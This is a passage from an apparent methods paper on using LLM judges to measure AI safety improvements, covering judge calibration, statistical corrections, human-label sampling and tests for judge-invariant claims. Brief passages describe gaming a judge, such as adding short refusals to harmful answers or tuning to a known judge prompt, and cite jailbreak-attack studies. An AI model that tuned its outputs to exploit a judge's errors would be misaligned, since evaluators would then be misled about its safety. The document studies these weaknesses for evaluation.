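An evaluator might withhold a judge prompt so that developers can't tune their systems to it. Bordes and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for private test questions, which prevent direct optimisation but make results harder to reproduce. The concern is reasonable because the prompt's exact wording can determine whether a trick works, as it did with the brief refusals that Zhou and colleagues added to harmful answers. A developer who knew the prompt could look for a style of answer that the judge would score incorrectly.

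But this argument doesn't apply when developers publish scores from their own judges. They already know the prompt, so withholding it only prevents outsiders from checking the result. The argument is much stronger for an independent evaluator who repeatedly tests other organisations' systems.

Keeping the judge's prompt secret gives limited protection, because a developer can train against the same judge model with its own prompts, and some weaknesses will probably carry over. If a published rubric defines harm well, a system trained to satisfy it should become safer. The danger is training that exploits the judge's mistakes. Keeping the test requests private makes this harder while still letting readers inspect the rubric.

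An evaluator who wants to keep the judge prompt's wording private during testing could publish the policy and rubric immediately and the full prompt afterward. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the prompt (a short code that changes if anyone edits the text) before testing would let readers verify that the prompt stayed the same. The evaluator could also score every response with both a public and a private prompt. Suppose most systems' failure rates are about 2 points higher under the private prompt, but one system's rate rises from 4% to 11%. That system may have been tuned to the public prompt, or its style of answer may happen to suit that prompt. The evaluator should therefore read the responses on which the two prompts disagree.

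## Checking the judges against human labels

A full description of the judge lets another team repeat the judging, but they will also reproduce any mistakes the judge made. To measure those mistakes, people have to label some of the same responses, which are called the calibration sample. A single agreement figure for responses from several systems can hide differential error, where the judge makes more mistakes on one system's responses than on another's. Checking a comparison between systems therefore requires enough human-labeled responses from each one.

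### Drawing the sample

Suppose a team wants people to check the labels that judges A, B and C from the earlier constructed case gave to responses from the base model and its safety-trained version. Raters should see each request and response, in shuffled order, along with the policy the judges applied. They should not be told which system wrote the response, how the judges labelled it or why the team selected it. A rater who knows that a response comes from the trained model may expect it to be safe, and one who knows that the judges disagreed may look harder for harm.

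*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends sampling responses at random within each condition, which here means each system. In a paired comparison, people should label both systems' responses to the same requests. Arawjo also warns against adjusting the judge after looking at the calibration sample, even informally, because the judge will then look more accurate on that sample than it is elsewhere. Any work on the judge prompt should therefore use separate pilot responses.

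Most of the labels in a simple random sample go to obvious refusals. The team can learn more from the same number of labels by sampling heavily where the judges disagree, then weighting each label by the number of responses it represents. For the base model's 500 responses, this might look as follows.

| Verdicts of the three judges | Responses | Human labels | Harmful according to people | Weight | Estimated harmful responses |
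|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safe | 357 | 60 | 2 | 5.95 | 11.9 |
| Split | 123 | 60 | 24 | 2.05 | 49.2 |
| All harmful | 20 | 20 | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| Total | 500 | 140 | 44 | | 79.1 |

The estimated harmful-response rate is 79.1 / 500, or 15.8%. Without the weights, 44 harmful labels out of 140 would suggest 31.4%.

People read 60 responses from the all-safe group and found two harmful ones, which comparing the judges with one another could not have revealed. These two represent about 12 harmful responses in the full set, but the 95% interval is wide, from 2 to 41, so the team shouldn't label only a handful from this group to save money.

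For the paired comparison, the team can group requests instead of responses. A request goes into the disagreement group if the judges disagree about either system's response, and people then label both responses.

### Correcting a measured rate

Once the team has estimated a judge's error rates, it can work back from the measured rate to the true one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests:

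estimated true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the true-positive rate. Specificity is the share of harmless responses that the judge labels harmless, or 1 minus the false-positive rate. In an earlier example, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity measured a rate of 22%. The correction gives (0.22 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.17 / 0.85 = 20%, the true rate.

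The denominator is called Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often. Dividing by a small index magnifies any error in the other numbers. The table below assumes a true rate of 10% and shows the effect of a one-point error in the team's estimate of specificity. The last two rows use the error rates that Yang and colleagues found on Chinese safety prompts.

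| Judge | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | Youden's index | Corrected rate, specificity 1 point too low (%) | Corrected rate, specificity 1 point too high (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90 | 95 | 0.85 | 8.9 | 11.0 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 64 | 88 | 0.52 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| WildGuard | 23 | 97 | 0.20 | 5.3 | 14.3 |

An error of one point is optimistic, because if the calibration sample contained 100 harmless responses, the standard error of WildGuard's specificity would be 1.7 points. A specificity estimate more than two points too low would give a negative harmful-response rate.

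### The interval around a corrected rate

A corrected rate is uncertain for two reasons, because the team judged a limited number of responses and because people labelled even fewer. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine both in one formula. Let *p* be the measured rate, *t* the corrected rate and *n* the number of judged responses, with *h*₀ harmless and *h*₁ harmful responses in the calibration sample. Then

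variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*h*₀ + *t*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*h*₁] / (Youden's index)²

With 500 judged responses and 100 calibration responses of each kind, the corrected rate for the judge in the worked example is 20%, plus or minus about 6.0 points. Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. In their simulations, with 1,000 judged responses and 200 human labels, the intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals built from the raw verdicts almost never did, except at a few true rates where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

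An equal split between harmless and harmful responses is usually not the best use of the labels. For a fairly accurate judge, the interval is narrowest when

*h*₀ / *h*₁ ≈ (1/*p* − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

In the example this ratio is about 2.5, so 200 labels should cover 143 harmless and 57 harmful responses. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates from a pilot of about ten responses of each kind and then choosing the rest. Here this reduces the uncertainty only slightly, from 6.0 points to 5.7, because half of it comes from having only 500 judged responses. The split is also hard to achieve in a fresh spot-check, since nobody knows which responses are harmful until people have read them.

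The team could instead ignore the judge and have people label 200 responses chosen at random. If they found 20% of them harmful, the interval would extend 5.5 points either way, which is slightly narrower than with the judge. The judge helps only if it scores many more responses. With 5,000 judged responses and the original equal split, the interval would shrink to about 4.5 points either way.

Even after correction, a weak judge may not improve on the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge does better, assuming it can score unlimited responses. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 89% when the true rate is 20%, 96% when it is 5%, and 98% when it is 2%. Safety-trained systems often have rates that low. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough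 on AlpacaEval.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's rate without estimating the judge's sensitivity or specificity. In its simplest form, it takes the judge's rate on all responses and adds the difference between the human rate and the judge's rate on the calibration sample. Suppose the judge flags 22% of 500 responses. In a random sample of 100 of them, the judge flags 24 and people label 21 harmful. The corrected rate is 22% + (21% − 24%) = 19%.

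A refined version called PPI++ gives the judge a weight:

estimate = human rate on the sample + weight × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the simple form, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The method chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise, so a nearly useless judge gets a weight near 0 and barely affects the estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested both families of correction on Chatbot Arena votes, using the human labels for only 10% of each set of 414 to 494 comparisons. According to Fiedler, PPI++ was more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula in the paper's simulations, especially with weak judges.

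Arawjo measures what the judge contributes as an effective number of human labels:

effective labels = labels / [1 − *r*² × (1 − labels / all responses)]

Here *r* is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. With 100 human labels for 500 responses and a true rate of 20%, the judge in the worked example has an *r*² of 0.67, which makes the 100 labels worth about 217. At a true rate of 2%, most of the same judge's flags are false alarms, so its *r*² is only 0.23 and the labels are worth about 122. Arawjo's rule of thumb is to aim for an *r*² of at least 0.4 and to drop the judge if its *r*² is below 0.2.

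PPI also works on a paired difference. Judge A's labels show a 6-point fall in harmful responses after safety training. Suppose people label both models' responses to 100 random requests, and their labels show a 2-point fall where judge A's show a 5-point fall. The corrected change is −6 + (5 − 2) = −3 points. If the human and judge labels differ on about 13 of the 100 requests, the correction alone is uncertain by 7 points either way, so these labels can't confirm that training helped. Halving that uncertainty would take 400 requests.

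Simple PPI requires a random sample. If a team samples disagreements more heavily, it has to weight both the human labels and the judge's labels when calculating the correction. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) addresses a harder case, in which the choice of human comparisons depends on earlier results and the aim is to rank many models.

Judge scores can need correction even when they agree well with human scores. Arawjo shows this with 860 student essays on four topics, which six models from six providers scored for quality. On a blinded random sample of 30 essays per topic, the models' average score had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the human scores, conventionally called substantial agreement. The model scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the trained raters' scores for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). The models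 had overrated essays on one topic and slightly underrated those on another. After correction with PPI, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different samples of 30 essays per topic, and the corrected test falsely found a significant difference in 5.0% of them, the intended rate.

Arawjo's simulations suggest that the risk of false findings on rating scales is greatest when kappa is between 0.8 and 0.9, presumably because a consistent judge has little random noise to mask a small bias. With yes-or-no labels, higher agreement lowers the risk, but one simulated judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37% of the time.

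### One calibration for two systems

PPI needs new human labels for every system. The Rogan–Gladen formula seems to need fewer, since a team could measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them. Lee and colleagues prove that this works even when the share of harmful responses changes, in which case PPI can be biased, but they assume that the judge's error rates stay the same. That assumption often fails when the responses come from another system.

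Sharing one calibration also can't correct a comparison that ranks two models in the wrong order. It divides the measured difference by Youden's index, which undoes the shrinkage that equal error rates cause but doesn't change the difference's direction. On Fiedler's biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, had scored Gemma well below Qwen.

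| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma 3 (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made an already wrong result much worse. Separate calibrations removed most of the bias, but the judge's Youden's index was only 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers, so the interval became too wide to use. PPI++ gave the right direction with no more labels in total than the shared calibration, but its estimate was three times too large and its interval missed the true value.

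Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's index for each system and the difference between the two indices, with intervals. Reporting these for the biology questions would have given a clear warning, because the index was 0.29 lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen and the interval for the difference (0.13 to 0.46) excluded zero.

The check can also miss a problem. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the interval for the difference in the index included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 15.6, while PPI++ put it behind by 0.9 points, with an interval that included zero. For a close comparison, a team should label responses from both systems and use PPI++, and should weaken its claim if the index is low for either system.

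### Labels needed to compare error rates

Crayton's estimate of 292 harmless responses per system applies to false-positive rates of 20% and 30%. Lower error rates vary less from sample to sample, so the same 10-point gap is easier to detect. The table shows approximately how many responses are needed for an 80% chance of finding the gap significant at the 5% level. The last two columns assume that people label a random sample in which 20% of responses are harmful.

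| Error rates of the two systems | Relevant responses per system | Labels per system to compare false-positive rates | Labels per system to compare miss rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | 137 | 172 | 687 |
| 10% and 20% | 196 | 245 | 981 |
| 20% and 30% | 290 | 363 | 1,452 |
| 40% and 50% | 385 | 481 | 1,923 |

Comparing miss rates takes four times as many labels because judges can only miss harmful responses. If 5% of responses were harmful, comparing miss rates of 10% and 20% would take nearly 4,000 labels per system. Sampling more of the responses that at least one judge flags reduces this number, but it doesn't help find harmful responses that every judge misses.

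Arawjo's minimum of 30 labels per condition is far smaller because it is meant for PPI, which includes the uncertainty about a judge's error rates in the final interval and so doesn't require showing that those rates differ. With 30 harmless responses from each system, a direct test for a difference in error rates would have an 80% chance of detecting one only if the rates were about as far apart as 10% and 40%. A paper with a check of that size shouldn't present having "found no difference" in the judge's errors as reassuring.

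### Judges that fail together

*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows how poorly judges can perform on the responses that most need checking. Its team collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four open models under several attacks. People labelled only responses that a first judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongReject, had already flagged as harmful. They agreed with it in 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper attaches 78% to this count and 22% to the harmless one, but the counts themselves show that the percentages are swapped.)

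The team then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for every combination of model and attack. Three of the judges were right 51%, 54% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests and 58% accurate on a larger Gemma model's.

Judges that did no better than a coin flip here may be more accurate on an ordinary benchmark, where most responses may be plain refusals. Judges usually label refusals correctly, but the first judge had filtered them out of these results. The judges are also from 2024, and some newer ones are much harder to mislead. But the flagged responses determine the published attack success rate, so poor accuracy on them matters a great deal.

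Adding judges would not have solved the problem. When all the other judges were wrong about a response, the three judges above were right only 23%, 17% and 30% of the time. If their errors had been independent, their accuracy would have stayed near 50% to 60%. For several kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous and still mostly wrong, so a spot-check needs to include responses on which they all agree.

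Correcting for false alarms also changed the ranking of attacks. The team multiplied each measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that people confirmed. In the paper's main example, the attack with the highest measured rate had the lowest rate after correction.

The scoring rule helps explain such a large change. Safety studies often count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of several responses to a request. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in 100 independent harmless responses. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request before counting a success.

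Its correction addresses only one of the judge's two kinds of error, though. Nobody labelled the responses that the first judge passed, so the team could remove false alarms but could not add missed successes. The corrected ranking is probably closer to the truth where false alarms are this common, but it could change again if the judge missed more successes under some attacks than others.

The paper also offers a benchmark limited to the 41 kinds of request that judges labelled most accurately, on which their average accuracy rises to 70%. This makes scores more dependable but drops the subjects that are hardest to judge, so a system that is unsafe mainly on those subjects would look safer than it is.

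### When informed people disagree

The corrections so far treat the human label as the truth, but some responses don't have a single correct label. One careful rater may call the faithful translation about smoking harmful, another may call it harmless, and a third may think either answer is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.

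When raters must choose one label, their choice doesn't show whether they would also have accepted the other. If people who accept both labels tend to choose "harmless", while a judge that also accepts both tends to choose "harmful", they will appear to disagree when they don't. Two judges can also match the human labels equally well but differ in which other labels they would accept.

Guerdan and colleagues compared forced choices with response sets, in which a rater marks every label that seems reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected for their agreement with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than those selected using the researchers' own method. A standard check against human labels can therefore lead to the wrong choice of judge even when the raters make no mistakes.

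A simpler remedy is to give raters a third option for when both labels are reasonable. In simulations for an earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it. With only one rating per item, decisions to allow or block a response differed from those of the full population of raters on 30% of items. A team should therefore have several people label each contested response and publish the distribution of labels.

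In the constructed example below, five people label 100 responses from each system.

| Raters who chose "harmful" | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's responses | 70 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Trained model's responses | 71 | 10 | 11 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Training cut the share of responses that a majority of raters considered harmful from 18% to 8%, but the share that at least one rater considered harmful barely changed, from 30% to 29%. Training mostly replaced clearly harmful responses with contested ones, which count as safe under a majority vote.

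Contested responses don't fit the Rogan–Gladen formula, which requires each response to be either harmful or harmless. PPI can use the share of raters who chose "harmful" as the human score, so a response with two such votes out of five counts as 0.4. On that measure, the rate in the example falls from 19.0% to 12.4%. The team should choose between this average and a majority rule before seeing the labels, because the improvement here is 6.6 points with the average and 10 with the majority rule.

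## When a safety improvement counts as judge-invariant

A safety improvement is judge-invariant if it holds under every admissible judge, even though the judges' scores differ. To test this, a team has to decide before seeing any results which judges are admissible, how far the harmful-response rate must fall, and how much helpfulness it is willing to lose.

Admissible judges must meet conditions on quality and independence. For example, a team might require each judge to catch at least 70% of the harmful responses in a human-labelled pilot and flag at most 15% of the harmless ones. It might also exclude any judge that was used to train the system.

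For the base and safety-trained models in the constructed three-judge case, suppose the team sets a margin of 2 points for safety and 5 points for helpfulness. Each judge's results then have to pass two tests:

- The whole 95% interval for the change in the harmful-response rate lies below −2 points.
- The whole 95% interval for the trained model's win rate lies above 45%, which is 5 points below an even split.

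The improvement is judge-invariant if every judge's results pass both.

The helpfulness test is a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that any loss is smaller than the margin. Failing to find a significant loss is much weaker evidence. With 50 prompts, a win rate of 40% would not be significantly below 50%, so a small study could find no significant loss even for a much less helpful model.

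Technology companies use similar rules to decide whether to release a product change. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's rules. An experiment might have to increase the minutes of music people play without reducing podcast listening by more than a set margin. Spotify also tests for any significant deterioration, because a result can stay within the margin and still be a real loss. For example, a win rate of 48% with an interval from 46.5% to 49.5% is within 5 points of an even 50%, but the whole interval is below 50%. A team whose model passes the helpfulness test should therefore write that it "loses less than 5 points", because "no less helpful" claims more than the test shows.

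### Why the test needs no correction

The rule that every test must pass is called an intersection-union test, which *Familial inference* (2022) traces to a 1982 paper by Berger. The team tries to reject the hypothesis that the improvement falls short under at least one judge:

H₀: for at least one judge, change ≥ −2 points or win rate ≤ 45%

H₁: for every judge, change < −2 points and win rate > 45%

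These are the results each judge would give with unlimited prompts, so they still include the judge's own errors.

Researchers who run several tests usually have to make each one stricter, because every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. In its 2017 draft guidance on drug trials, the US Food and Drug Administration calculates that three independent tests at the 5% level have a 14% chance of at least one false positive, and ten have a 40% chance. A team that ran three judges and based its claim on whichever one showed an improvement would have this problem.

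The intersection-union test avoids this problem. Suppose training makes no difference under judge C. The team can make a false claim only if C's safety test passes by luck, which happens at most 2.5% of the time with a 95% interval. Requiring A and B to pass as well can only lower that chance. The limit holds for any number of judges, however closely their errors are related.

Requiring every test to pass reduces power, the chance of confirming a real improvement. If three independent tests each have 80% power, all three pass 51% of the time. If each of three judges has both a safety test and a helpfulness test, all six pass 26% of the time. The loss is smaller when results are positively correlated, as they probably are when the judges read the same responses.

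Schultzberg and colleagues show that such a rule needs higher power in each test. One safe method is to divide the acceptable 20% risk of missing a real improvement equally among the six tests, so that each has 96.7% power. If training has no effect on helpfulness, a single judge's test needs about 790 prompts for 80% power and about 1,440 for 96.7%. With the 500 prompts in the constructed case, its power is only 61%.

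Some statisticians would loosen the individual tests instead. Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*, note that if a drug has no effect on either of two outcomes, two independent tests at the 2.5% level will both pass only 0.06% of the time. Testing each outcome at 15.8% would raise that combined risk to 2.5%. But if the drug affects only one outcome, the test on the other would pass by chance 15.8% of the time. Niehaus and colleagues accept that the usual level is right when the aim is assurance about each outcome. They quote the FDA's final guidance, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), as calling looser levels "not acceptable" for that reason. Anyone who calls an improvement judge-invariant is offering the same assurance about each judge.

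AI researchers already use the test for other purposes. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), for example, accepts a change to an image generator only if the generator's results stay within a margin on each of two benchmarks.

### Applying the test to three judges

| Judge | Change in harmful-response rate (95% interval) | Safety test | Win rate in % (95% interval) | Helpfulness test |
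|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 (−8.8 to −3.2) | Pass | 52 (47.6 to 56.4) | Pass |
| B | −7 (−10.6 to −3.4) | Pass | 47 (42.6 to 51.4) | Fail |
| C | +1 (−1.3 to +3.3) | Fail | 44 (39.6 to 48.4) | Fail |

The improvement is not judge-invariant, but it fails for different reasons under judges B and C. Judge B's win rate is within the margin, but its interval is too wide. If the true win rate under B is 47%, the team would need about 4,900 prompts for an 80% chance of passing. More prompts are unlikely to help with judge C, whose interval already excludes a 2-point fall in harmful responses. Helpfulness also falls significantly under C, since the whole interval for the win rate is below 50%.

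The team could accurately write: "Safety training lowered the harmful-response rate by more than 2 points under judges A and B, but not under judge C. Only judge A's results rule out a 5-point loss in the helpfulness win rate." The results do not support the claim that the trained model is "safer and no less helpful".

*ContextAdapt* (2026), which tests how models adapt their answers to context, sets a good example by recalculating its main results under each judge and keeping those that hold. For instance, the gap between high-stakes and low-stakes cases is 9.2 to 11.3 points under every judge. An effect involving national-security confidentiality is 78.3 points under the whole panel but absent under GPT-5.6 Luna alone, where the two rates are 75.0% and 75.6%, so the paper uses that effect only as an illustration.

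### One poor judge can block a real improvement

Even a large safety improvement can fail the test under a weak judge. WildGuard's error rates on Chinese safety prompts would shrink any true difference to a fifth of its size. The true rate of harmful responses would have to fall by more than 10 points for the measured drop to exceed the 2-point margin, so nearly every realistic improvement would fail if the panel included such a judge.

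Judge C may be a weak judge too. Going by the human labels in the constructed case, about 79 of the base model's 500 responses were harmful. C flagged 40, so it caught at most about half of the harmful ones. A pilot would probably have shown that C did not meet the 70% requirement, and the team could have excluded it before the main run.

Excluding C after seeing the results is much less convincing, because a team could find some fault with any judge whose results it disliked. If the team discovers a real defect late, it should publish the results with and without that judge, then repeat the comparison on new prompts with the revised list of judges.

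A team could also decide in advance that an improvement need only pass under two of the three judges. Each test would then have to use a 1.25% level to keep the overall risk at 2.5%, because if the improvement were absent under two judges, it could pass by luck under either of them and also pass under the third. The safety improvement would still pass under judges A and B at that level. But two judges with the same blind spot could outvote a better one, so careful admission rules are a better protection against a poor judge.

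### When a judge follows its own policy

Judge C might also disagree because it applies a different definition of harm. Giving every judge the same written policy does not always prevent this, because judges often keep applying the definition they learned in training.

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, by Anissa Alloula and colleagues, tested 13 judges, three of them specialised safety models. The judges mostly classified users' requests as safe or unsafe, and the results were similar when they judged responses. They were about as accurate with no definition of safety as with the team's standard definition, which resembles those of the leading AI companies.

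The team then changed the definition in two ways. One version counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other counted even neutral information about a sensitive subject as unsafe, so asking where to find resources on self-harm was unsafe. On a set of French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese prompts, the new definitions required changing more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average.

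The judges seem to have understood the definitions well enough. When the team had them sort prompts into "class 1" and "class 2" using the same definitions, without mentioning safety, they changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most judges could also apply an absurd rule under which only ball sports were unsafe, but Tiny Aya and the Claude models still made mistakes on 15% to 45% of dangerous requests unrelated to sport. Alloula and colleagues conclude that people who mean to apply their own policy may end up applying a frontier AI company's policy instead.

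This appears to conflict with Weng and colleagues' finding that judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts when a strict policy became lenient. But that change only affected how serious a violation had to be to count. Weng and colleagues also chose half of their main sample from cases where the strict and lenient human labels differed, although such cases make up only about 10% of the source benchmark. It may be fairly easy to make judges more lenient about borderline cases and much harder to make them call something dangerous that they learned to treat as harmless.

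People can check whether a disagreement is an error by labeling the disputed responses according to the written policy. If the policy determines the label, a judge that gives a different one is wrong, even if its own rule is sensible. If it doesn't, the judges are filling a gap in the policy in different ways, and the team has to decide what the policy should be.

Suppose the disputed responses give general financial advice. The team could write: "The harmful-response rate fell by more than 2 points under a policy that permits general financial advice, but we found no such fall under a policy that forbids it." This is more useful than saying only that the judges disagreed, because readers can tell which result applies to them.

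Admission tests should include cases where the written policy differs from common practice. Testing ordinary accuracy is a poor substitute for including these cases, since Alloula and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a judge's accuracy and how readily it follows a new definition.

### Why agreement is not proof

A judge can give very stable verdicts because it fails to detect important changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some edits changed only the style or layout of a claim, while others made it stronger or broader, for example by removing a hedge or changing "in this basin" to "in all basins". Three people checked which edits changed what was claimed.

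The judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have mattered. Removing a hedge changed the verdict 21.0% of the time. Chen and colleagues also prove that stability puts no limit on how insensitive a judge can be. For example, a judge that gives every response the same label is perfectly stable, and two such judges can agree perfectly.

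That experiment was about exaggerated claims, so its figures don't carry over to safety. The distinction still matters for the invariance test, because insensitivity affects its two halves in opposite ways. If a judge can't detect harm, it will measure little improvement and the result will fail the safety test, whereas a judge that can't detect a worse answer will measure little loss, so the result will pass the helpfulness test.

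Suppose training removes a necessary step from 15% of answers and leaves the rest equally good. The trained model's win rate would be 42.5% under a judge that detects every missing step, which is below the 45% limit, but 47.5% under a judge that detects only a third of them. With enough prompts, the trained model would pass under the second judge. To guard against this, the team can include some answers that it has deliberately made worse and use only judges that detect the difference.

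Judges may also agree because they prefer the same presentation. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that pairwise comparisons reveal only the sum of an answer's quality and the judge's preference for its presentation. A longer answer that often wins could be better, or the judge could favor long answers, and collecting more comparisons doesn't separate the two. In the paper's tests, GPT-4o-mini preferred the more elaborate version in every pair with equal content, while frontier judges did not have this bias. A team can measure the preference by showing the judge short and long versions of the same content, or use a few trusted human labels to check whether a correction helps.

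#### Rankings from judge scores alone

*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows when judge scores are enough to recover the true ranking of systems. Yes-or-no labels are enough if the judge is better than chance and has the same error rates on every system. With three or more possible scores, the ranking can be impossible to recover even from judges that treat every system alike, and adding more such judges doesn't help.

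In this constructed example, a judge scores answers from two systems on a scale of 1 to 3. It gives a 2 to half of the answers that deserve a 1, and scores all the others correctly.

| System | Score of 1 (%) | Score of 2 (%) | Score of 3 (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, judge's scores | 30 | 40 | 30 | 2.00 |
| Y, judge's scores | 20 | 65 | 15 | 1.95 |
| X, true scores | 60 | 10 | 30 | 1.70 |
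| Y, true scores | 40 | 45 | 15 | 1.75 |

A judge can score one AI system above another that is actually better. A perfect judge could have given the same scores to a different pair of systems, so the scores alone can't show which ranking is right. In practice, whether this is a problem depends on the data. Vossler and colleagues found that rankings on GPQA and SummEval were robust to reasonable doubts about the judges, while those on Omni-MATH were not. This is a good reason to use yes-or-no harm labels in the invariance test.

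#### What a few human labels add

Without outside information, even a unanimous panel of judges doesn't reveal the true rate of harmful responses, because the judges might all be responding to a feature unrelated to harm. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, with no restriction on how the judges' errors are related, their verdicts are compatible with every true rate from 0% to 100%.

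Minimum accuracy figures from human labels narrow the range. If a judge catches at least a share *a* of harmful responses and correctly passes at least a share *b* of harmless ones, then

(measured rate + *b* − 1) / *b* ≤ true rate ≤ measured rate / *a*

Suppose human labels show that judge A catches at least 70% of harmful responses and passes at least 97% of harmless ones on each model's responses. Ignoring sampling error, the true rate of harmful responses is between 9.3% and 17.1% for the base model and between 3.1% and 8.6% for the trained model. These ranges don't overlap, so training must have reduced the rate by at least 0.7 percentage points. This holds even if judge A's error rates differ between the models, as long as they stay within those limits.

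The same calculation shows that disagreement can rule out both judges being right, though agreement can't prove that they are. If judge B met the same accuracy limits as judge A, its measured rate of 25% would mean that at least 22.7% of the base model's responses were harmful. That contradicts the maximum of 17.1% from judge A, so the two judges can't both be that accurate under the same policy.

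#### Accuracy that does not carry over

Human labels for an earlier system may be misleading for a new one, even if the system's identity is hidden from the judge. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) cites an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successful runs among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Length may not be the cause, but a system that produces longer runs could still get a lower score from all three judges.

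The same could happen with safety training that makes responses longer. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful short responses and 40% of harmful long ones, and wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses. The base and trained models both respond harmfully 20% of the time, but 80% of the base model's harmful responses are short, compared with 20% of the trained model's. The judge therefore flags 80% of the base model's harmful responses and 50% of the trained model's, so the measured rate falls from 20% to 14% even though the true rate is unchanged.

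Correcting the trained model's score with the base model's error rates makes this worse, because it gives 12%. In general, the error in a corrected rate is

[true rate × (new sensitivity − old sensitivity) + (1 − true rate) × (old specificity − new specificity)] / (old sensitivity + old specificity − 1)

In the example, this is 0.20 × (0.50 − 0.80) / 0.75, or −8 points. Two systems swap ranks if the difference between their errors is larger than the true gap and has the opposite sign.

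If every judge on the panel makes errors on long responses, they could all show the same false improvement, and repeated votes from each judge wouldn't reliably correct it. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, using the same pair of error rates to correct four agents' scores left errors of up to 24.5 points and never recovered the full ranking in 250 attempts. Having people check a random sample of each agent's runs kept the average error below 0.3 points.

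### Every judge, an average judge or one validated judge

Researchers could reasonably base a safety claim on agreement among all judges, on an average over many judges, or on one judge validated against a written policy.

Unanimity makes the claim useful to readers who disagree about which judge to trust, because anyone who accepts one of the admissible judges has a reason to accept the result. A large improvement under one judge also can't hide a failure under another. However, one poor judge can block the claim, and teams have an incentive to run few judges. Three passes out of three are also weak evidence about judges the team did not run. If the three were a random sample of all admissible judges, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with the improvement holding under as few as 37% of them. Ten passes out of ten would raise that figure to 74%. The safest wording is therefore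 "under all three judges tested", unless the team ran every judge on its admissible list.

One bad judge has less effect on an average, and the average becomes more precise as the panel grows. Averaging works well when judges make mistakes on different records. Weng and colleagues found some evidence of this pattern for errors caused by rewording a policy. Among the records on which at least one of two judges changed its verdict, both changed on fewer than 20%.

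But Vossler and colleagues point out that averaging assumes that errors cancel, which fails when judges share the same errors. It is also unclear which population of judges the average should represent. For example, a developer that releases five similar models shouldn't get five times the weight. In the constructed case, the mean fall of 4 points would not pass the safety test as a claim about judges in general, because the three judges differ so much. If further judges varied as much and the mean stayed the same, the team would need about 21 of them to pass.

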